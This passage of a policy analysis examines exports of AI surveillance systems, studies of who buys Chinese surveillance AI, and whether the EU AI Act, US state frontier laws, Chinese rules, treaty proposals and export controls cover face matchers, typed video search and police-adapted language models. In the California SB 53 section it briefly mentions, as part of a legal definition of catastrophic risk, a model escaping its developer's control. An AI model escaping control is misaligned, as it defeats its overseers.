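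On 18 November 2020, Ugandan police arrested Bobi Wine, a presidential candidate whose official name is Robert Kyagulanyi. Protests followed, and 54 people died in two days. Police confirmed that the Huawei cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 suspects they arrested, according to a Quartz article preserved by the AI Incident Database. At least one later account overstates this by crediting the cameras with all 836 arrests.

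Human Rights Watch describes a spate of abductions and arrests of government critics, opposition supporters and people accused of joining the protests. In March 2021 the internal affairs minister gave parliament a list of 177 people in military detention whom the security forces had arrested since 18 November 2020.

Uganda is therefore a confirmed case of a government using an imported system against people suspected of taking part in political protests. It is much harder to say how much the AI contributed, because the police did not say how many suspects they found by matching faces and how many by having officers watch recordings. They could also have made mass arrests using informers and phone records, and facial recognition plays no part in whether a civilian is held in a military cell.

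### How economists counted the deals

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues looked for wider patterns in AI trade deals between 2008 and 2021. They began with 1,300 sources that Feldstein had collected for a 2019 report on AI surveillance. Software extracted the exporter, importer, company and year from each source, and at least one research assistant checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an AI trade deal.

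The researchers then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report. This added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. A report about surveillance states might have singled out certain companies, so they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database. They ended up with 1,636 deals, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

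China accounts for 250 of these deals and the United States for 215. The April 2025 version of the study also gives figures of 238 and 211 for only the 100 largest economies, the sample used for the statistics. China's lead is narrow on either count, but in the smaller sample its deals reached 83 countries, while US deals reached 57.

The number of deals is a rough measure, because a system for one building counts as much as a system for a whole country. The researchers found prices for only about 5% of deals. The count also includes private buyers and some deals that weren't for cameras. One Israeli entry, for example, is for "digital intelligence" that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

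China competes with many other suppliers, and its 250 deals are only 15% of those counted. It leads in the narrower group of smart-city deals with 158, followed by Germany with 124. The average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5 AI deals, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States, so nearly two-thirds were with suppliers from other countries. Mature democracies had more than twice as many deals on average, though they are also richer.

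Some of the trade also goes into China. The German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge that joins Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. IPS reports that Korean, Israeli and American companies have sold surveillance technology in Africa alongside Chinese companies. Feldstein told a US congressional commission that Chinese companies there often face stiff competition from companies based in liberal democracies.

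### Who buys from China, and when

China exports a great deal of almost everything, so a large number of AI deals might only reflect its size as a trading nation. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods in United Nations trade data, chosen to represent frontier technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics. They estimated:

$$T_{ijs} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_i + \beta_2 A_s + \beta_3\,(C_i \times A_s) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{ijs}$$

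- $T_{ijs}$ is 1 if country $i$ exports technology $s$ to country $j$, and 0 if it does not.
- $C_i$ is 1 if the exporter is China.
- $A_s$ is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI.
- $\beta_3$ measures China's special advantage in surveillance AI, beyond what its other exports and other countries' AI exports would predict.
- The controls include both countries' GDP and the distance between them, and $\varepsilon_{ijs}$ is everything else.

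A typical exporter is about 36 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than to sell it another frontier technology (the estimate of $\beta_2$ is −0.356). For China, $\beta_3$ adds 47 points, so China is about 12 points more likely to sell surveillance AI. China's advantage is the largest of any country and more than 10 points larger than the American one.

The researchers used similar equations to compare buyers. They classified a country as an autocracy or weak democracy if it scored below 7 on Polity, a scale of political institutions from −10 to 10.

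| Comparison | Estimate, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| China's advantage in exporting surveillance AI | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| Extra tendency of autocracies and weak democracies to import surveillance AI from any country | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| China's extra tendency to sell it to those regimes | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| The same tendency for the United States | −1.5 | 7.7 |
| Rise in the chance that those regimes import it from China when unrest is one standard deviation higher | 7.3 to 9.7 | 4.1 to 4.8 |

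The estimates for China's political bias and for unrest are only about twice their standard errors, which measure imprecision. They only just pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, so they are much less certain than the estimate for China's overall advantage.

The evidence for China's advantage comes from comparing AI deals, drawn from company announcements and news reports, with other trade, drawn from official statistics whose categories are broad enough to include steam turbines. This mismatch affects every exporter, so it would explain China's lead only if Chinese companies announced more of their deals than others do. U.S. companies might have kept quiet about sales to autocrats, but the results barely change when the United States is excluded.

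With income and distance held constant, autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 points *less* likely than mature democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, that gap almost disappears. The 3.3-point figure therefore means that they are about as likely as mature democracies to import surveillance AI, not that they are much more likely to.

China's sales show a clearer political pattern. China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its other frontier exports. Chinese aid does not explain this. The bans that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on some of their own sales probably don't either, because the first came in 2018 and deals before then show a similar pattern, though the estimate for those deals is smaller, at about 17 points, and significant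 only at the 10% level.

The method may explain part of the contrast with other technologies. China seems to sell the comparison goods to nearly every country, so measuring whether any trade took place can reveal little political bias in those sales. But the bias towards autocracies remains when the researchers measure the amount of trade instead, so the method cannot be the whole explanation.

These regimes were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest, but no more likely two years before the unrest or in the two years after it, which suggests that unrest is one reason they want the technology. Mature democracies did not respond this way. The effect is smaller for smart-city deals, at 4 to 6 points. The matching estimates for American AI are also positive but very imprecise, so the study cannot show that governments facing unrest turn to China in particular.

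The same economists found a similar pattern among Chinese police in "AI-tocracy". But a foreign safe-city contract can take years to plan and finance, so some of the deals signed during unrest were probably in preparation before it began. In those cases, the unrest may have sped up a purchase the government already wanted to make.

### Do the imports damage elections?

Beraja and colleagues also checked whether elections got worse in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest. They combined 27 yes-or-no questions about elections, such as whether opponents could run and foreign monitors were present, into an index. They compared each country's average score in 2005–2007 with its average at the end of the period.

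Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, index scores fell by an extra 0.56 points in those that had imported one standard deviation more Chinese AI during unrest. That is a large difference, since the standard deviation of the index among such regimes is about 0.6. With controls for total AI imports, unrest, trade and GDP, the difference was between 0.53 and 0.70.

The researchers think the AI imports and the worse elections more likely both resulted from governments tightening their control, and they do not conclude that the AI caused this decline. Two other findings fit that explanation. These regimes also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and AI bought from the United States during unrest is also associated with a decline, estimated at 0.67 points, though with a much larger margin of error.

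For smart-city deals alone, the estimated decline is only 0.21, with a standard error of 0.24, so it could easily be zero. If imported cameras were themselves undermining elections, there should be a clear decline for these deals.

The index has another weakness, which the study does not discuss. A country loses points for riots after an election, violence against demonstrators and deaths around polling day. Countries with more turmoil will tend to have more imports "during unrest", and turmoil also lowers their scores. The researchers control for total unrest, which should help. But when they split the index into parts, the largest decline, 0.77, was in peaceful elections, while the part covering whether opponents could compete fairly showed no clear change.

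The study also found that, among these regimes, 1 of the 21 that had imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the imports made no difference.

The trade study provides good evidence about who buys Chinese surveillance AI and fairly good evidence about when they buy it, but little evidence about what would have happened to their politics without the purchase.

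### A stronger test, of a different technology

Carter and Carter tried to measure the effect of the technology itself, using records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used generalised synthetic control, which draws on data from countries without such projects to estimate how much digital repression each recipient would have had without Huawei. They attributed the difference between this estimate and what happened to the project. The method allows for effects that take several years to appear, because Huawei often needs that long to finish the work.

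Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects increased online surveillance, internet shutdowns, content blocking, and the targeting of people for their posts in autocracies, but they found none of these effects in democracies. They also found no link between repression and the growth of digital infrastructure in general, which makes it less likely that another supplier's network would have had the same effects.

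This is better causal evidence than the trade study's election results, but it is mainly about the internet. Huawei's networks generally include equipment that can inspect and block traffic. Researchers have found such equipment in 72 countries and documented its use for censorship in at least 18. An effect on internet shutdowns is weak evidence of whether face matching helps police break up a protest. A government might also order new equipment because it has already decided to become more repressive, and the method cannot fully correct for that decision if it doesn't show up in earlier data.

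The two studies also differ on which countries buy. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects followed market size, demand for cheap telecoms and earlier Chinese aid, and that regime type did not matter. The trade study found that regime type mattered and aid did not. Both could be right, since almost any government wants a cheap phone network, while surveillance AI appeals especially to governments that fear their own people.

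### The case against technological determinism

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who dispute the idea that Chinese technology spreads authoritarian rule. They think this fear repeats, in reverse, the mistake of American policymakers who expected the internet to bring democracy wherever it went. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to expect one designed for state control to increase repression under governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

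In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, Mueller and Yoo (2023) study internet standards rather than cameras. They examine New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol that Huawei proposed to a United Nations agency and that several member states blocked. They point out that China already controls its internet very effectively without such a protocol, and they consider a commercial motive for the proposal just as plausible as a political one.

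The comparison with safe cities is loose, because a protocol carries everyone's traffic for every purpose, while a police force buys a command centre to watch people. But the claim covers only governments that are not already authoritarian, and for those it agrees well with Carter and Carter's results. Neither is much reassurance to people living in autocracies, where better tools can make an existing government more effective.

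A government also has to be able to use what it buys. Feldstein argues that surveillance technology strengthens repression in countries with powerful security services, such as Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe, and is less useful where the state is weak. An alert is of little use if nobody is available to stop the suspect. Gagliardone (2020), who studied Chinese support for African communications, found that more financing from China had not led to more authoritarianism or to wider adoption of a "Chinese model" of the internet. Gagliardone does acknowledge abuses of Chinese-built surveillance systems, so the finding describes the general trend rather than every project.

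Law and public scrutiny differ even among European buyers. When the campaign group Privacy International asked the French city of Valenciennes about its Huawei cameras, officials released the contract, the technical specifications and a map, according to *Huawei in Valenciennes*. Serbia kept its contract secret and went on installing cameras in Belgrade although facial recognition had no basis in Serbian law, according to the University of Lodz's *What’s Next for Huawei’s Safe City Project in Belgrade?* (2021). The data protection commissioner's objection gave critics an official ally but did not stop the installation.

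Myanmar shows why it is risky to rely on a buyer's current institutions. Four of its safe-city projects were under way before the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. The new rulers then planned five more with technology from Dahua, Huawei and Hikvision, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar expands facial recognition-ready surveillance ‘safe cities’*. A study that classes buyers by regime type could record the early projects as sales to a government with some democratic limits, even though the army later took control of the cameras. Safe-city systems last for years, and in Mauritius the payments alone run for two decades, so a system can outlast the safeguards in place when it was bought.

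### Are the exported systems still narrow?

Narrow models can do most of the recognition tasks in these contracts. Accounts of the systems in Uganda, Nigeria and Myanmar mention faces, number plates and alarms. Huawei's smart-city systems routinely use facial recognition and traffic software from YITU, a specialist Chinese company. The main exception may be social media monitoring, though older packages could have relied on keyword searches.

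It is unclear whether foreign police now have vision-language features, such as the typed video search that Hikvision sells in China. The trade study covers deals only through 2021, so it cannot settle the question. Hikvision supplies some of Myanmar's cameras, but the police there may not have its newest software.

The technical obstacles to exporting typed search are small. A foreign police force could keep its cameras and replace only the local servers, as some Chinese authorities have done. Such an upgrade might never appear in a count of safe-city deals, because it would not require a new safe-city contract.

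## Which AI laws and treaty proposals reach surveillance systems

Premise 2 is that rules aimed at frontier general-purpose models do not cover narrow AI. Most of these rules have published definitions or thresholds, so anyone can check whether they apply to a particular surveillance system.

### Three systems to test

A face matcher connected to a live watchlist is a narrow AI system. Training the matcher takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the earlier estimate.

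Typed video search is general-purpose, but the model behind it can be fairly small. It might use the same two-network design as CLIP, whose developers made 32 passes over their 400 million captioned pictures. If the larger version needs about 175 billion operations for each pair of picture and caption, the total is:

400 million pairs × 32 passes × 3 × 175 billion operations ≈ 7 × 10²¹ FLOP

Alternatively, a vision-language model could write a description of each clip, and ordinary software could search the descriptions. Qwen2-VL-7B, the small open model that did best in one of the face-matching tests, could write the descriptions. Its language part has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the language part took about 3 × 10²³ operations (FLOP), not counting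 the training on pictures.

The last system is an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, adapted by a police force to its own files. DeepSeek-R1 is a realistic choice, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adapting it takes far less compute. Suppose the police fine-tune it on 200,000 documents, as many as the Shanghai prosecutors used, with 2,000 tokens in each. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one pass over the documents takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not much more than training the face matcher.

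### The EU AI Act's duties on models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for particular uses of AI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition gives self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example. The legal test therefore depends on what a model can do, whereas Wang and colleagues classify models mainly by how developers trained them.

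"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler indicative test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that pass this test but can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

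The face matcher fails both parts of the test. Even a much larger matcher would fail the second part, because it outputs a list of numbers.

Whether typed video search meets the guidelines' test depends on the model behind it. The two-network model fails both parts because it uses too little compute and generates only embeddings, even though it is general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' definition. The model that writes descriptions passes both parts. The law treats the two models differently, although an officer who types "woman in a red hat" might see the same results from either product.

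DeepSeek-R1 clearly counts as general-purpose, but the duties fall on the company that puts the model on the European market. That company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter documentation duties if the model is open-source. A police force that adapts the model becomes responsible for it as a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15,000 times the compute the police used in the example.

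The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. DeepSeek-R1 falls below this threshold, as does OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds comparable capabilities.

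An explanatory passage in the Act counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for such models. The adapted DeepSeek-R1 stays below 10²⁵ under either method.

Crossing the threshold would not do much to limit surveillance. The code of practice that developers can follow to meet these duties focuses on help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could manage all four risks well and still sell its model to a police force that uses it to read people's messages.

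### The EU AI Act's rules on uses

The Act's rules on uses apply to narrow and general-purpose AI alike. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, of which six bear directly on surveillance:

- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- recognising emotions at work or in schools
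- sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies or behaviour
- live remote identification by police in public places.

Police may use live facial recognition in public only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lists the other two as preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours in urgent cases. Police could therefore look for a murder suspect in a crowd of protesters, but they could not use the cameras to identify everyone there.

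This ban covers only use, so companies may still sell live facial recognition to European police. The ban on inferring race, religion or political opinions from biometric data also covers sale and supply. But *Article 5* exempts some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A broad reading of this exemption could let European police buy something like the Uyghur detector that officials in Guangxi and Beijing wanted. A narrower reading would limit it to sorting files that police already hold lawfully, which would fit the purpose of the ban better.

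The ban on predicting crime applies when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. It would probably cover the model that Guizhou Normal University proposed, which would judge people by their personality and emotional state. It would not cover a tool that helps an officer assess facts linked to an actual crime. The Act allows emotion recognition in police interview rooms but treats it as high-risk. Its definition of emotion recognition covers intentions as well as emotions, so it would include the cameras that companies in Beijing advertised as able to measure a suspect's core motivation.

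High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain requirements. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes remote facial recognition but not one-to-one checks at a passport gate. The list also covers software that police use to weigh evidence, profile suspects or estimate the risk of reoffending. Suppliers must test these systems, keep records and allow human oversight. In most cases, two qualified people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face generally need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours.

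Searching video by clothing largely escapes these rules. The Act defines remote biometric identification as establishing who someone is, typically by comparing them with a reference database, and a search for a red hat doesn't do this. It isn't biometric categorisation either, because a hat is not a physical or behavioural characteristic. A search for a beard, a limp or a skin colour might be. If police used the results to profile a suspect, that use could also count as high-risk, but the search tool alone seems not to be covered.

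The legal status of the adapted language model depends on its task. The same copy of DeepSeek-R1 could summarise patrol reports, which would probably not be high-risk, and also assess evidence or recommend a sentence, which would be high-risk.

### The dates after the 2026 revision

A Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), an amending law dated 8 July 2026, changed the Act's timetable. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the main dates are now:

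| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on surveillance |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
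| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The amending law delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies need to follow were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. As a result, the Act's requirements for using facial recognition to search recorded footage are still a year away, although the ban on live use by police has been in place for almost two years. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

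### National security and exports

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the revised text, shows that this exclusion survived the revision. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency but not a police force investigating burglaries. Because the use must be "exclusively" for those purposes, the Act should still apply when police use a face matcher that an intelligence agency also uses. This limit is harder to enforce when the government that claims the exclusion also keeps the details secret.

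The bans generally do not cover exports. The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available in the Union, and "putting into service" as supplying it for use there. A European company could therefore build an ethnicity detector and sell it only to a foreign police force without breaking the ban on such systems. The Act applies to suppliers and users abroad if the system's output is used in the Union, but it would not cover alerts on a police officer's phone in Kampala.

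Surveillance sold as a service may be an exception. The Act covers organisations located in the Union that use AI systems under their own authority, so a company that ran a foreign watchlist from an office in Paris might be responsible. This would be an unusual way to sell surveillance, and it is unclear how courts would treat it. For ordinary sales, any restriction has to come from export licensing.

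### American frontier and biometric laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 1/25 of the threshold compute, and the face matcher with less than a millionth.

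The law's definition of catastrophic risk also has little to do with ordinary surveillance. It covers the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. If a police department used a frontier model to read residents' posts, that would probably not meet this definition, however many people it watched.

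New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar design and uses the same compute threshold. Large developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An audit might reveal a lot about how a company manages catastrophic risks, but these laws impose no duties on police departments that adapt a model.

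Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 directly covers face matching. It requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, regardless of how much compute they use, and it lets the people affected sue. But the law exempts state and local government and their contractors, so it doesn't cover a police department that uses the same software as a shop.

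The law can still affect police through their suppliers. Clearview AI, which sells searches of billions of faces collected from the internet, settled a case under this law in 2022. It agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, and not to sell access to Illinois police for five years.

Some American cities and states restrict government use of facial recognition more directly. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it. These laws can stop agencies from using a face matcher even if it needs hardly any compute, but a ban on facial recognition doesn't necessarily stop police from tracking someone by their clothes. The American company Veritone sells a tool that tracks people by features such as body size, hair and accessories. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that police could use it where facial recognition is illegal.

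European data protection law is broader because it covers public bodies too. Police may process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and the law authorises it. Footage of a recognisable person and patrol reports that name someone are also personal data. Typed search and the adapted language model therefore need a legal basis even when the AI Act does not treat them as high-risk.

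### China's rules on facial recognition and generative AI

China also regulates facial recognition according to how it is used. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology. If they rely on consent to process face data, they usually have to obtain it separately. They can't make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. The rules forbid facial recognition in private spaces such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. Organisations that store face data on 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

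These are meaningful limits on a gym, a hotel or a housing estate, but they would do little to stop a police watchlist. The measures allow facial recognition cameras in public places if they are necessary for public security and have a visible sign. The ministry that leads the police helped write the rules, and China's privacy law lets state bodies process personal data to carry out their legal duties. The measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms.

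A separate regulation on public security video systems took effect in April 2025. It can make surveillance easier because it requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days and gives police and state security agencies access to it when their duties require it.

China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Companies must keep forbidden political content out of their models' answers, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that use a model without offering it to the public, so they cover DeepSeek's public chatbot but not a police bureau that runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers. These rules helped produce the censorship that ASPI found when it tested Chinese models, so they extend state control over information more than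 they limit it.

None of these Chinese rules uses a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would have made training compute one of the criteria for identifying "critical AI". Chinese academics wrote that draft, and it has no legal force.

### Treaties that set limits on training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed their proposed treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for training above 10²² FLOP, and cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

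The face matcher would need no approval. The draft would also require owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities. But 16 H100s running at a third of full speed could train the matcher in a little over three hours, so a developer could stay well within the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want to refine it to exclude "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheck and image recognition. That change could place facial recognition entirely outside the treaty.

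Of the two video search designs, the two-network model would narrowly avoid the approval requirement. Training a new model that writes descriptions would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code and could restrict the developer to approved techniques. The inspectors would be looking for steps towards superintelligence, and nothing in the draft requires them to reject a model because police might use it.

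The treaty would stop a developer from training a new model as large as DeepSeek-R1. But the existing model would remain available, and police could fine-tune it without permission because their fine-tuning uses less than a hundredth of 10²² FLOP. The treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI that its designers consider safe.

The head of the treaty's technical body would decide which activities are safe enough to exempt, but the United States and China would each have a veto. China could therefore block an attempt to exclude surveillance from these exemptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but would require a two-thirds majority of a 15-country council to approve an exemption.

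*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would examine the models, and countries would have to pause any that posed an unacceptable risk. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, which would avoid the AI Act's exemption for national security.

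The proposal does not name a threshold, because its designers want the safety institutes to set and revise it. Their review of earlier proposals found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest comes from a 2023 treaty proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. They also recommended a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP in *Taking control* (2023), arguing that the vast majority of AI development needs far less.

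The choice of threshold makes a large difference to typed search:

| Threshold, in FLOP | Where it appears | Which models exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Both video search models and DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10²² | Approval under Scher and colleagues' treaty | The search model that writes descriptions, and DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10²³ | The EU's indicative test, which also considers output; a treaty by Tolga Bilge | The search model that writes descriptions, and DeepSeek-R1 |
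| 10²⁴ | The ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty; the ban in *Taking control*; a proposal by Robert Trager and others | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption of systemic risk; PauseAI's proposal | None of them |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | None of them |

The face matcher's estimated compute is below every threshold. The much larger hypothetical commercial matcher described earlier, at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, would exceed the lowest threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, so Premise 2 may have an exception there.

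These results could also change as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over three years, developers could use less than 10²² FLOP to train a model as capable as the one that writes descriptions. Partly for this reason, their treaty would restrict research into better algorithms. Both treaty proposals would let officials change the thresholds.

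### How the three systems fare

| Rule | Face matcher on a live watchlist | Typed video search | Open-weight language model adapted by police |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on models | No | Only if the model generates text or similar output | Yes for the original developer, no for the police |
| EU AI Act, rules on uses | Police use banned in public, with exceptions | Probably not when searching by clothing | Depends on the task; weighing evidence is high-risk from December 2027 |
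| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | No | No |
| European data protection law | Yes, with strict limits on biometric data | Yes, when people are identifiable | Yes, when it processes personal data |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Yes for private companies, no for police | Only if a private company scans faces | No |
| China's facial recognition measures | Yes, with broad room for public security | No, unless it also recognises faces | No |
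| China's generative AI measures | No | No, if police use it internally | No, if police use it internally |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | No approval needed | Approval needed only for a new model above 10²² FLOP | No approval for the adaptation; a new model as large as DeepSeek-R1 banned |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Almost certainly not | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold and how officials count fine-tuning |

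Premise 2 holds for face matching, apart from the possible exception at 10²¹ FLOP. But the rules also fail to cover some general-purpose systems. Whether a system is covered often depends on the amount of compute, the type of output or who did the last round of training.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

Wang and colleagues would expect results like these. They argue that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a rule for it can only target features common to all of them, such as size and compute. Those features are easy to measure but are little help in identifying any particular harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". For example, a compute threshold can exclude a cheap disinformation bot and still cover a harmless climate model.

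Technical criteria also give companies a reason to redesign their products to avoid the law. Wang and colleagues compare this to the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops, which target one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. A surveillance vendor could similarly choose a search model that produces embeddings to avoid the EU's duties on models that generate text. Those duties are probably too light today to make this worthwhile.

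They therefore recommend that lawmakers generally regulate applications and their consequences. They accept technical criteria as a last resort, under three conditions:

1. A rule that ignores the technology would be impractical.
2. The harm is severe and plausible, and results from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its costs.

They give facial recognition as an example of a technology that might justify such a rule, citing Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who want to ban it outright because faces are so central to identity and social life. Such a ban targets a specific technology but defines it by function, so it would cover a face-matching model of any size.

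Heim and Koessler would reply that compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter, to find general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities. They don't want compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, and they think most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on it. A threshold that doesn't cover a face-matching system is working as intended, because the system's dangers are already known and other laws can address them.

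This reply is strong for face matchers. A compute threshold low enough to catch one would cover a week's work on a single A100, so regulators would have to examine the work of many students and small companies. Lower thresholds for particular subjects can make sense. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But for faces, regulators would learn far more from the training data and the intended use than from any compute figure.

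The reply is less convincing for typed search and adapted language models. These are general-purpose systems whose risks depend mostly on what the police do with them, as Wang and colleagues argue, and testing whether the original model can help with weapons would not reveal those risks. The two positions are still compatible, because a government can use compute to decide which models to test for catastrophic dangers and write separate rules for what the police may do. The EU has tried to do both.

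Use-based rules also need courts that can enforce them against the police. China has no independent courts, and its facial recognition rules give the police wide discretion, so moving from compute thresholds to use-based rules would change little there.

Wang and colleagues also suggest looking for obstacles outside the AI that make harm difficult. In their example, someone with good instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory. The equivalent obstacles in surveillance include separate databases, short retention periods, and the need for an officer to read a file or a judge to sign a warrant. Language models could do some of the reading, but lawmakers can still limit how long agencies keep footage and which records they combine, and decide when they need a warrant. These rules would apply to a face matcher, typed search and an adapted language model alike, because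 all three depend on the records police can collect and keep.

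## Which export controls reach surveillance systems

The EU AI Act does not stop a European company from building an ethnicity detector and selling it only to foreign police, so any restriction on that sale has to come from export law. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The requirement can depend on the product (an item control) or on the buyer (an end-user control). Controls on advanced chips are item controls based on how fast a chip calculates, regardless of its use.

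The United States has applied all of these to surveillance companies or to the chips they might buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences.

### Fingerprints are listed but faces are not

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled product a code. In the August 2026 version on the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, entry 3A980 covers equipment that identifies people by voice. Entry 3A981 covers polygraphs, fingerprint systems, equipment for analysing psychological stress, and electronic tags for prisoners. Exporters need a licence to send these products to most countries. Congress suspended such licences for China after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

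Neither entry mentions faces, so an American company needs a crime-control licence to sell most foreign police forces a system that searches millions of fingerprints, but not one that does the same with faces. The only obvious reason for the difference is that the list is old.

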